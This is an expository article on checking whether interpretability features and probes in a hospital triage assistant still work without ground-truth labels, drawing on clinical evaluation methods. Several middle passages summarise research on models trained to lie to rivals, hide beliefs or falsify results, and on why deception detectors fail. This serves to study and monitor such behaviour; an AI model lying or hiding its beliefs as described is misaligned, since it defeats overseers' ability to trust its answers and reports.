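| Claim about the danger feature at the rural hospital | What a test needs |
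|---|---|
| Raising it moves notes up the queue more often than a matched control does | Unlabelled notes and access to activations |
| Its values stay within the range seen in the city | Unlabelled notes from both hospitals |
| It is higher on notes about patients in danger | Concept labels |
| The alarm catches at least 80% of patients in danger | Concept labels, including for notes that set off no alarm |
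| Patients do better when the edited urgency level replaces the original one | Outcome labels |

The top two claims are about the assistant, which researchers can run as often as they like. The others are also about patients.

A chart can often supply concept labels. Nurses record blood pressure on arrival, so a program could check a feature named "low blood pressure" on every note. Checking a feature named "in danger" takes more work because a clinician has to read the chart and make a judgment, which may be wrong. The hospital could choose a narrower name to make checking easier, but the claim would be weaker, since a low-blood-pressure alarm would miss a stroke patient whose pressure is normal.

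Danger is also rare. If 2% of patients are in danger, a clinician who reads 500 random notes will find about ten such patients, too few to estimate well what share the alarm catches. Reading 5,000 notes would turn up about 100. If the alarm caught 80 of those, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way.

### Notes that differ in one fact

Researchers can also create concept labels by writing notes in pairs. For example, they take the note "crushing chest pain, sweating, blood pressure 85 over 50" and change only the blood pressure, to 125 over 80. The editor knows which version describes the worse state, so nobody has to find out what happened to the patient. If the danger feature is higher on the worse version in 57 of 60 such pairs, it responds to blood pressure. Other pairs should add alarming words without adding danger, for example by inserting "no chest pain,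 denies collapse" into a note about a twisted ankle. A feature that responds to alarming words rather than danger would rise on the edited note too.

Pairs are especially useful when two things always coincide in the source data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Matched prompts differ only in the word "ally" or "rival". On ally prompts, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, so a probe fitted only on those prompts could be tracking either one.

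One Gemma-2-9B model had learned through reinforcement learning to lie to rivals every time. A probe fitted on its ally prompts, where the true bit and the prescribed answer match, had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival prompts. It ranked them almost perfectly backwards, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. A probe fitted on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000, so the true bit was still readable from the activations. That probe had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from including prompts where the true bit and the prescribed answer differ. But more ally prompts could not have shown which of the two the original probe was tracking.

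The city notes may contain a milder version of this problem. If nearly every patient in danger arrives by ambulance, a feature for ambulance arrival will look like a danger feature. Testing it on more city notes won't help much, but a few dozen pairs of notes that differ only in how the patient arrived would help.

A pair tests a single fact in an altered note. It doesn't show how the feature combines several signs, or how often those signs occur among rural patients. Some altered notes will also be unlike anything a nurse would write, such as one that records a blood pressure of 85 over 50 in a patient who is "chatting and comfortable".

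### Repeating the edit and comparing ranges

The rural hospital can't test the city team's original prediction about the edit, because it was about missed cases, and without outcome labels nobody knows which rural notes those are. The new prediction has to cover a group that anyone can identify, such as all notes marked "can wait". On the figures from the worked test, the danger edit would move about 115 of 1,000 such notes up the queue, and a random edit about 63. If the rural hospital gets similar numbers, the edit's effect on the assistant has carried over. In the city, 7 of those 115 patients would have been in danger, but the rural hospital could see the same number of notes move up even if none of its patients were.

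Researchers could repeat Che and Li's installation and removal tests to find out whether the assistant uses the feature on rural notes. The tests need matched pairs of notes, one about a safe patient and one about an endangered patient, which the researchers could write.

Comparing a feature's range in the two hospitals doesn't require any edits. Suppose the danger value runs from 0 to 8 in the city, but 12% of rural notes exceed 8. The city threshold will probably set off more alarms in the rural hospital, but the values alone don't show why. Rural patients may be sicker because they wait longer before coming in, or the rural form may contain a phrase that raises the feature on every note. The hospital could tell these explanations apart by copying some city notes into the rural form and running both versions. The same range in both hospitals would be mildly reassuring, but a feature can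 keep its range and still track something else in the rural hospital.

### When two features agree

The hospital might also compare two danger features that researchers found separately, perhaps a probe and an SAE latent. Suppose each is right on 80% of notes. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of notes (0.8² + 0.2²), and when they agree they are right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every note but are still right on only 80%. High agreement can mean both features are accurate or both make the same mistakes, and the hospital can't tell which without labels.

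The two features are likely to share errors when both come from the same city notes. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B three times from different random seeds and fitted a new probe on ally prompts each time. All three probes ranked the rival prompts backwards.

Disagreement between probes is more informative. Jayabahu also gave Llama-3.1-8B the game under a range of system prompts and compared two probes under one of them, one fitted on that prompt and the other on a reference prompt. Both were perfect on new ally trials. On the same rival trials, their AUROCs for the true bit were 0.080 and 0.986, so they ranked the trials in nearly opposite orders. A team could have noticed this disagreement without knowing the true bits, but it wouldn't have known which probe to keep.

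### Rehearsing with hidden labels

More elaborate methods also try to judge predictions without labels. *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations* (Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reports that its method can identify unreliable predictions on skin images, tissue samples and clinical notes. Before relying on any such method, a hospital should try it where the results can be checked.

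The team can test the whole procedure by rehearsing it where labels exist. If the city hospital has a children's clinic with labelled notes, the team can hide those labels and treat the clinic as the rural hospital. It chooses the feature, layer and threshold using only labelled notes from the rest of the city hospital and unlabelled notes from the clinic. It writes down how many endangered children it expects the alarm to catch and how many false alarms it expects. Then it fixes its choices and predictions, reveals the labels and scores the result once. If the team changes the feature after seeing the score, it needs another domain with hidden labels for the next attempt.

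A probe should be tested at a specific threshold, because AUROC alone can make it look much better than it is. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for detecting when an AI agent falsifies something. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsified runs at a threshold meant to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns. With a 1% target, it caught 18.9%.

Freezing the feature also matters because refitting it in each domain tests the fitting method instead of the feature. When Jayabahu refitted the Llama probe for each of 14 system prompts, its AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

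Because of the transportability problem, a successful rehearsal supports using the feature in the rural hospital only if the clinic differs from the city in the same ways that the rural hospital does. The clinic's patients are younger, but its notes may be written by the same nurses, on the same form, as the city's. Success there would suggest that the feature still works when patients' ages change, but wouldn't show whether it works with a new form or with "CP" for chest pain. A small outlying clinic with its own form would be a better choice, even if it had fewer labelled notes.

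Repeating the rehearsal in several domains shows roughly how much the results vary. If the rural hospital were a random draw from the same pool as nine rehearsed domains, it would have a 1 in 10 chance of doing worse than all nine. Jafar and colleagues effectively ran nine rehearsals by testing on each of nine medical collections in turn after training on the other eight. But hospitals with labelled notes are rarely a random sample of hospitals, so the risk for a rural one is probably higher than 1 in 10.

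### From easy questions to hard ones

The notes that most need an alarm may also be the hardest to label. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied this problem by training models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains Bob. In the addition task, for example, the models add one to the first digit of the true sum when the prompt contains Bob, so they accept 31 + 25 = 66. The team made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

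In the hardest test, they trained linear probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored the probes by how much of the gap they recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained on Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53, which is the floor, and one trained on the true labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, which is the ceiling. The best kind of probe averaged 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. So the activations often still contained the right answer when the model gave a wrong one, and probes trained on easy questions could find much of that information.

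The best probe recovered 92% of the gap on which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on science questions. These results leave out two datasets where the floor and ceiling were too close for a meaningful score. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's contexts, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answers instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose margin over chance was at least 95% of the best layer's, a rule that needs only source labels.

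They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It looks for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, so it needs labels only to decide which end of the direction means "true". It recovered 54% of the gap when fitted on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. Since the extra unlabelled data did harm here, a hospital could also get worse results by adding its own unlabelled notes.

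They also tested for unusual internal states. They collected the probe outputs from every layer for each of Alice's easy questions, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to them, and measured how far each new question fell from it. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the probe. But the distance doesn't measure error alone. In a task about book authors, the models had hardly learned Bob's wrong rule, and the AUROC was still at least 0.72.

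Mallen and colleagues had to be able to score their probes, so they couldn't use questions that human experts can't answer. Their study is itself a rehearsal for that case. Its harder questions differ in simple ways, such as having larger numbers to add, and its errors follow a rule the researchers planted. A hard triage note, by contrast, is often one that physicians disagree about, and the assistant's mistakes probably don't follow any single rule.

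### When nobody can label the concept

Deception detectors are even harder to test. Researchers can often check whether a model's statement is false, but testing a detector also requires knowing whether the model was trying to deceive, and they have no record of that. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples anyone can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty.

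The researchers give three reasons why a model's false answer may not be a lie. First, the model may produce the answer as a trained reflex. If it has learned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Second, the model may be playing a part. One honesty benchmark casts the model as a secret agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it included stage directions about its rigid posture, as if it were writing fiction. Third, the prompt may change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise, so it may have believed the claim.

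Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation slightly and checking whether the behaviour changes as it would if it were part of a deliberate plan. Their example is a dog that whines at the door because it wants to play outside. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Paired notes use the same idea, but it is harder to apply here because changing the prompt can also change the model's beliefs or start a new role-play.

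They also consider several ways around the problem, including taking labels from a model's written reasoning, training known beliefs into a model, and hoping that detectors built on simple cases will work on serious ones. They object that nobody can currently test this last hope, because the serious cases have no trustworthy labels, but they don't claim that it is wrong.

The most direct later reply is *Did you lie?* by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and kept only runs in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. To check that the belief held beyond the training examples, they gave some of the models new tasks that depended on it, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective's ending depends on the speaker's gender. They then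 tested detectors that had worked well on models following instructions to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

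Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so 0.5 is chance. Anyone who tested these detectors on instructed lies would have been badly misled about how well they detect lies a model was trained to tell. The probe on the answer itself still had an AUROC of 0.75, so much of its loss in balanced accuracy seems to come from the threshold, which the team had set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

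A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the test favoured it because the researchers had selected runs by the same kind of evidence. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this circularity is hard to avoid. Confirming that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so the test set can only contain lies that someone can already detect in some setting.

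They also found an error in the code an earlier study released for setting its threshold. That study had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms, but the corrected detection rate was 73.2%.

Weak labels can make a detector look better as well as worse. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) is a meta-analysis of software that detects human lies. It estimates that accuracy may be 5.7 percentage points higher in studies where nobody could verify who was lying than in studies with clear, verifiable labels. The studies differed in other ways too, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

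### Probes where checking is expensive

Sometimes an answer key is possible but costs too much to use every time. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) wanted to train Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims in long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro could check each claim by searching the web, but they estimate that scoring 300 training steps this way would have cost about $344,064. Instead, they had Gemini label a set of examples, trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict those labels, and rewarded Gemma according to the probes' predictions. Scoring the same 300 steps with the probes cost about $3,818.

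The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, mostly because it used the probes as a monitor. Only 10 of those percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims unaided. Another 13 came from correcting or retracting claims that the probes had flagged, and 35 came from putting those corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

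The probe that flagged false claims had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation, but at a fixed threshold in actual use it caught only 56% to 61% of them. About 85% to 88% of the claims it flagged were false. Conditions had also changed since validation, because the probe was now applied to the retrained model's activations, on passages that another probe had picked out.

Gemini also scored the final answers, using the same prompts and tools that had produced the training labels. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the probes will learn to accept it, Gemma may learn to make it, and the evaluation won't count it as an error. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by checking many labels by hand. A hospital could use the same method by having a senior clinician label a few hundred charts and training a probe to imitate those judgments. A different clinician should then score the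 results, because otherwise the scores would only measure how well the probe had copied the first clinician.

### Testing the names of clinical latents

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, tested names for clinical latents on new patients, including patients at other hospitals. They trained SAEs on numerical summaries that other models had produced from abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and blood tests at Stanford. They kept the 397 latents that predicted at least one future disease. For each latent, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 20 patients with high values to 20 with values at or near zero, and described in one sentence what set the first group apart.

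Gemini then received the description and 40 new patients in random order, half with high values and half with values at or near zero, and had to sort them into those two groups. A description passed if Gemini sorted at least 30 of the 40 correctly, which random guessing would achieve about twice in a thousand attempts. For latents from radiology reports, 88.6% of the descriptions passed on new Stanford patients, and 76.6% and 86.7% passed at two outside sites. The sorting test needs no outcome labels, although Holland and colleagues had used outcomes to choose the 397 latents.

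This is a good test of whether a name predicts when a latent is active, but a fairly easy one. Sorting patients with high values from patients with none doesn't require a precise description, and "seriously ill" might be enough for some latents. Holland and colleagues suggest also comparing patients with high values to clinically similar patients in whom the latent is inactive. The result for any single latent is imprecise, since a description that is right 75% of the time could easily score from 62% to 88% on 40 patients.

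A latent can also fail the test and still represent something real. Only 52.5% of the latents from CT scans passed, but Gemini judged them from the written reports, not the scans. Radiologists who looked at the scans saw that one failed latent was active in patients with severely distended, fluid-filled bowels, which the reports didn't consistently mention.

The team also used the same frozen SAEs at every site to test whether the latents still predicted disease, which does need outcome labels. Of 4,463 associations found at Stanford, 74.3% reappeared at the first outside site. The second site had no usable blood-test data, but 54.7% of the associations from scans and reports reappeared there. A latent for metastatic cancer had 32 associations at Stanford, of which 26 reappeared at the first outside site and none at the second. Holland and colleagues suspect that the second site records diagnoses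 differently, so the failure may come from the outcome labels rather than the latent.

One label-free check, the SAE's reconstruction accuracy, gave a useful warning. Reconstructions stayed accurate across sites for scans and blood tests but got steadily worse for reports, and disease predictions also weakened most for reports at the second site. The sorting test gave no such warning, since 86.7% of the report descriptions held up at the second site. Neither result shows whether a fixed alarm threshold would carry over, because the team rescaled each latent's values separately at each site before testing the associations.

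## How far can expert judgment and later outcomes stand in for ground truth?

A clinician who labels the rural hospital's charts can be wrong, and so can a blood test or a discharge record. Medical researchers evaluate a new test by comparing it with a reference standard. Mermel (2021) explains in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* that this standard is the best available way to establish whether a patient has a condition, and that AI researchers usually call it ground truth. To label patients as "in danger", the hospital could use a panel of physicians, a combination of tests, or each patient's later outcome.

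### Physicians who disagree

Emergency physicians often disagree about urgency. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had 20 of them rate health messages and case descriptions on a scale from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department now", with five physicians rating each case independently. Of the 667 rated cases, the team classed 217 (33%) as ambiguous because the ratings were too far apart. Agreement on these was near chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.041, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.863 on the rest. Sorting cases by agreement guarantees a gap between the two groups, so the share of ambiguous cases is more informative. That share might be lower for nurses' notes, which usually include vital signs, because 133 of the 217 ambiguous cases were posts from an online forum.

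A single label for an ambiguous case depends heavily on who is on the panel. Replacing one physician with a language model changed the panel's median rating in 32% to 39% of the ambiguous cases, depending on the model. A physician who later reviewed 20 of the most ambiguous cases agreed with the median in only six.

Unusually strict or lenient physicians explain little of the disagreement in another large dataset. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians judged whether a chatbot's answer met a written criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, but differences in strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in their judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% of variance that neither the physician nor the criterion explains as noise. This overestimates the noise, because that share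 also includes real differences between good and bad answers. Two physicians judging the same case disagreed about 22% of the time, which corresponds to a within-case variance of 0.11, or about 61% of the total variance.

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A panel might therefore agree more about triage patients if it saw complete charts, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

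Physicians can also interpret the labels differently. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists reviewed 50 labels from a benchmark for language models that advise on cancer treatment. One agreed with all 50 and the other with 34. Most disputes were about whether a case contained enough information or whether the treatment could be better. The first oncologist applied the written definitions strictly, while the second may have followed their own clinical practice. Perfect agreement with the labels shows that someone can apply the definitions consistently, but not that the definitions are clinically right.

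Readers often can't tell how good a panel was. A systematic review, *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, found that 83% of studies left out details needed to repeat the panel's procedure, and only 21% gave a figure for how reproducible its diagnoses were. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition, the researchers hid the results of all but one of the tests under evaluation from the experts, and had two panels judge the same 20 patients to measure agreement. The rural hospital could do the same, hiding both the danger value and the assistant's urgency level.

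The panel should assess the patient's case rather than the assistant's explanation of it. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cautions that a score for written reasoning is not direct evidence of a model's internal reasoning or of benefit to patients.

### Tests that are themselves imperfect

Laboratory tests can also need interpretation. Pathologists usually settle whether a skin lesion is melanoma by examining tissue under a microscope. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

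Researchers can combine several imperfect tests into a composite reference. Suppose two tests each detect 80% of endangered patients and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. Counting a patient as endangered if either test is positive detects 96% but wrongly flags 9.75%. Requiring both to be positive detects only 64% but wrongly flags 0.25%. The rule therefore determines which kind of error the reference mostly contains.

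A composite is also biased towards the tests that form part of it. *When Diagnosis Meets Reality* counted a patient as having malaria if either microscopy or PCR, a test for the parasite's DNA, was positive. That made 98 of 106 samples positive, of which PCR had detected 81. Each of the other 17 was either an infection that PCR missed or a microscopy error, and the composite can't show which. Any positive PCR result makes the composite positive, so PCR can't produce a false positive against it and its specificity must be 100%. The paper reports 75%, so there is an error somewhere. The hospital should therefore keep the assistant's urgency level out of any composite it uses to score the danger alarm.

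### Outcomes that treatment changes

Treatment can change a patient's later outcome, so the outcome can be a misleading reference even though it seems more objective than expert judgment. Suppose a hospital's alarm correctly identifies 100 patients in danger, and prompt care prevents 60 of them from collapsing. If the hospital uses collapse as its reference, it will count those 60 correct alarms as false.

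*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. Doctors sometimes withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, and the patient then dies without anyone learning whether they would have recovered. Such decisions, or fatal complications, left that outcome unknown for 1,429 of the 2,497 patients. A model trained with all of these patients labelled as unable to recover would largely learn to predict when doctors limit treatment.

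For each patient, the team used three to five experts' estimates of the chance of recovery had treatment continued. They trained neural networks, varying how much the training relied on these estimates and on known poor outcomes.

| Extra weight in training | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
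| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The three models ranked patients with known outcomes equally well but gave very different probabilities. Of these patients, 68% recovered, and predicting 68% for everyone would score about 0.22. Both models with extra weight did worse than that.

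The small gap between the model and the experts in the last row isn't strong evidence of accuracy either. The model achieved it partly by giving nearly all these patients a very low chance of recovery. If the experts share the treating doctors' pessimism, the model could agree with them and still be too pessimistic. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as evidence of what experts believe, not as true outcomes.

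Hospitals record some outcomes only for patients whom doctors chose to test. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* describes this problem in imaging, where a study that uses biopsy as its reference includes only patients whom doctors referred for biopsy. Breast-screening studies often use two years of follow-up instead of biopsy for women with negative scans.

Suppose 200 patients are in danger and the triage alarm flags 140 of them (70%). The wording that sets off the alarm also worries doctors, so they test 90% of the flagged patients and 20% of the others. Even if the tests are perfect, they would confirm danger in 126 flagged patients and only 12 unflagged ones, so the alarm would seem to catch 91% of patients in danger (126 of 138). Testing a random sample of the unflagged patients would let the hospital correct this estimate.

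A prediction can also score well because it comes after doctors have noticed the problem. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared a sepsis model with signs that clinicians had already recognised the condition, such as antibiotic orders. Accounting for these signs lowered AUROC across four sites only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, so late predictions don't explain most of the model's performance. This check doesn't help with outcomes that treatment changed.

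### A good alarm and an imperfect panel

Suppose an alarm sounds for 90% of patients in danger (a true sensitivity of 0.90) and stays silent for 90% of safe ones (a true specificity of 0.90). The hospital scores it against a panel with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Of 1,000 patients, 200 are in danger.

The table also includes a worse alarm that responds to alarming words. The same words mislead the panel, so the alarm and the panel both miss the stoical patients and overreact to dramatic notes.

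| True state and panel's label | Patients | Better alarm sounds | Vocabulary alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In danger, labelled in danger | 160 | 144 | 150 |
| In danger, labelled safe | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| Safe, labelled in danger | 40 | 4 | 40 |
| Safe, labelled safe | 760 | 76 | 40 |

The better alarm's errors are independent of the panel's. It sounds for 148 of the 200 patients the panel labels in danger (apparent sensitivity 0.74) and stays silent for 688 of the 800 labelled safe (apparent specificity 0.86). The 36 endangered patients it caught and the panel missed count as false alarms.

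The vocabulary alarm has a true sensitivity of 0.75 and a true specificity of 0.90. Measured against the panel, its sensitivity is 190/200 and its specificity is 760/800, both 0.95, so the hospital would choose the worse alarm.

The distortion can be much larger when danger is rare. If 2% of patients are in danger and the panel is the same, the better alarm's apparent sensitivity drops to 0.30, because the panel wrongly flags about three patients for every endangered patient it finds.

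In simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, comparisons of sensitivity and specificity between two tests were also strongly biased only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other didn't. Some evidence suggests that AI models and physicians do share errors. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), dermatologists were much less accurate on skin images that AI models had misclassified, and they identified none of the basal cell carcinomas among those images. The images may be ambiguous. Some may also have wrong labels, in which case the dermatologists and the models could both have been right.

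### Estimating accuracy without a perfect reference

Latent class methods treat the patient's true state as unknown and estimate it together with the tests' error rates. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to do this with two tests in two populations where the condition is not equally common. If a share θ of a population has the condition, and the tests have false-positive rates α₁ and α₂ and false-negative rates β₁ and β₂, then

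P(both positive) = θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂

Similar equations give the chances of the other three combinations of results. The four chances add up to 1, so each population gives three independent numbers. Two populations give six, enough to solve for the four error rates and the two values of θ. The equations also have a second solution, with "in danger" and "safe" swapped, so researchers need an assumption to rule it out, such as that the tests are better than chance.

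Hui and Walter applied the method to two tuberculosis tests, using data from a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimates are close to these rates, but the patients came from the same sanatorium study, and the comparison doesn't check the false-positive rates.

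The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. A hospital can't safely use city and rural notes as the two populations if one set uses a different template that causes a higher false-alarm rate.

It also assumes that the tests' errors are independent once the patient's true state is known. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, although both tests in their own example were skin tests. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, does not assume independence between two antibody tests, because both measure the same biological process. Two probes on the same activations are probably at least as dependent. For example, if the nurse doesn't write down that the patient is sweating, neither probe can use that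 information. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that mild cases can also create dependence, because every test is more likely to miss them.

For example, suppose two danger probes each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, in departments where 10% and 30% of patients are in danger. If their errors were independent, 4% of endangered patients would be missed by both probes, and 1% of safe patients would be wrongly flagged by both. Suppose the actual rates are 12% and 6%. Solving the equations that assume independence then gives each probe an estimated sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.96, and estimates that 15% and 31% of patients are in danger. These six estimates reproduce the six observed numbers exactly, so the hospital can't detect the wrong assumption by checking the fit.

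Researchers can add terms for shared errors, but the data may then contain too little information for a unique answer (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021, *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*). Simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* suggest that wrongly assuming independent errors is much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. That isn't always true for very similar tests. In the department with 30% of patients in danger, treating the second probe as perfect would give the first a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.92, closer to the truth than the latent class estimates. Pairing a probe with a blood test would be safer than pairing it with another probe.

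### Keeping disagreement in the score

Researchers can evaluate a model without reducing physicians' conflicting opinions to one label. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023), a Google study of skin photographs, used ranked lists of possible diagnoses from several dermatologists to sample many plausible versions of the right answer. It then measured how often a classifier's top three diagnoses included the sampled answer.

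In one case, six dermatologists were split mainly between melanoma and hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. One classifier left melanoma out of its top three and matched 70% of the sampled answers. Another included both diagnoses and matched every sampled answer. At least a quarter of the images had substantial uncertainty about the top diagnosis, and overall accuracy could vary by up to 4% between samples. The results depend on how much the researchers choose to trust the dermatologists. The method also treats the dermatologists' opinions as independent, so a mistake they all shared would make the wrong diagnosis look certain.

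Lionetti and colleagues adapt the AUROC by counting each case as partly positive and partly negative. If pᵢ is the share of physicians who consider patient i in danger, then

soft AUROC = Σ pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) / (n⁺n⁻)

The sum runs over all pairs in which the alarm ranks j above i, n⁺ is the sum of all the p values, and n⁻ is the sum of all the 1 − p values. Suppose 5, 3, 2 and 0 of five physicians consider four patients to be in danger. One alarm ranks the patients in that order, while another swaps the first two and the last two. With majority labels, both alarms have a perfect AUROC of 1.0. Their soft scores are 0.84 and 0.64. (Even the best order scores below 1, because the physicians disagree about two of the patients.)

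This scoring changed which image classifier ranked first on several of the medical tasks that Lionetti and colleagues tested. Most of those comparisons involved only four classifiers, so they don't show how often the choice would change in practice.

A simpler option is to report results separately for each level of agreement. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares three radiologists and several AI models with the majority labels of five other radiologists. The three matched that majority 95% of the time when the five agreed unanimously or nearly so, but only 63% of the time when they split three to two. For medical devices visible on chest X-rays, the radiologists' F1 score was 0.98 at high agreement, over 22 points above GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. On the three-to-two cases, the models scored slightly higher than the radiologists (about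 0.76 against 0.72), so a comparison limited to those cases would have hidden the models' weakness at high agreement.

The hospital could report its alarm's performance separately for unanimous and disputed notes. But unanimous notes are probably easier, so good results on them wouldn't show that the alarm works on disputed ones.

Linzmayer and colleagues also compared the spread of physicians' ratings on ambiguous cases with the spread of five answers from each of 12 language models. No model matched the physicians closely, and the models' answers generally varied less. A close match would show that a model reproduces the physicians' uncertainty, but not that it can identify which patients are in danger.

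### Expert review of discovered features

Experts can also judge what a discovered feature means. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a Google project in which a generative model changed one visual attribute of an image at a time, and the researchers kept the attributes that most affected an image classifier's prediction. A panel that included clinicians and social scientists then sorted these attributes into known associations, associations in the literature that needed more statistical checks, new ones worth investigating, and ones that probably reflected confounding or another bias.

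One classifier predicted lower haemoglobin when the eyeliner in a photograph was thicker, probably because women wear makeup more often than men and tend to have lower haemoglobin. In chest X-rays, a classifier that predicted patients' race responded to the apparent position of the collarbone, which also depends on whether the patient stood or lay in a hospital bed for the scan. The researchers found that the proportions of standing and lying scans in the dataset differed by race in the expected direction.

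If changing an attribute changes the prediction, that is causal evidence about the classifier, provided the generative model didn't change anything else that affects the prediction. The panel's explanation of the association is still a hypothesis. For example, the project linked pale eyelid margins to high blood sugar, which fits earlier research on diabetes and eyelid glands, but Lang and Cole-Lewis suggest the link only as a subject for further study.

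The hospital could show the notes with the highest danger values to a similar panel, which should include both physicians and people who know how staff produce the notes. For example, if a nurse recognises a phrase that the ambulance form adds automatically, the researchers can test the phrase's effect with paired notes.
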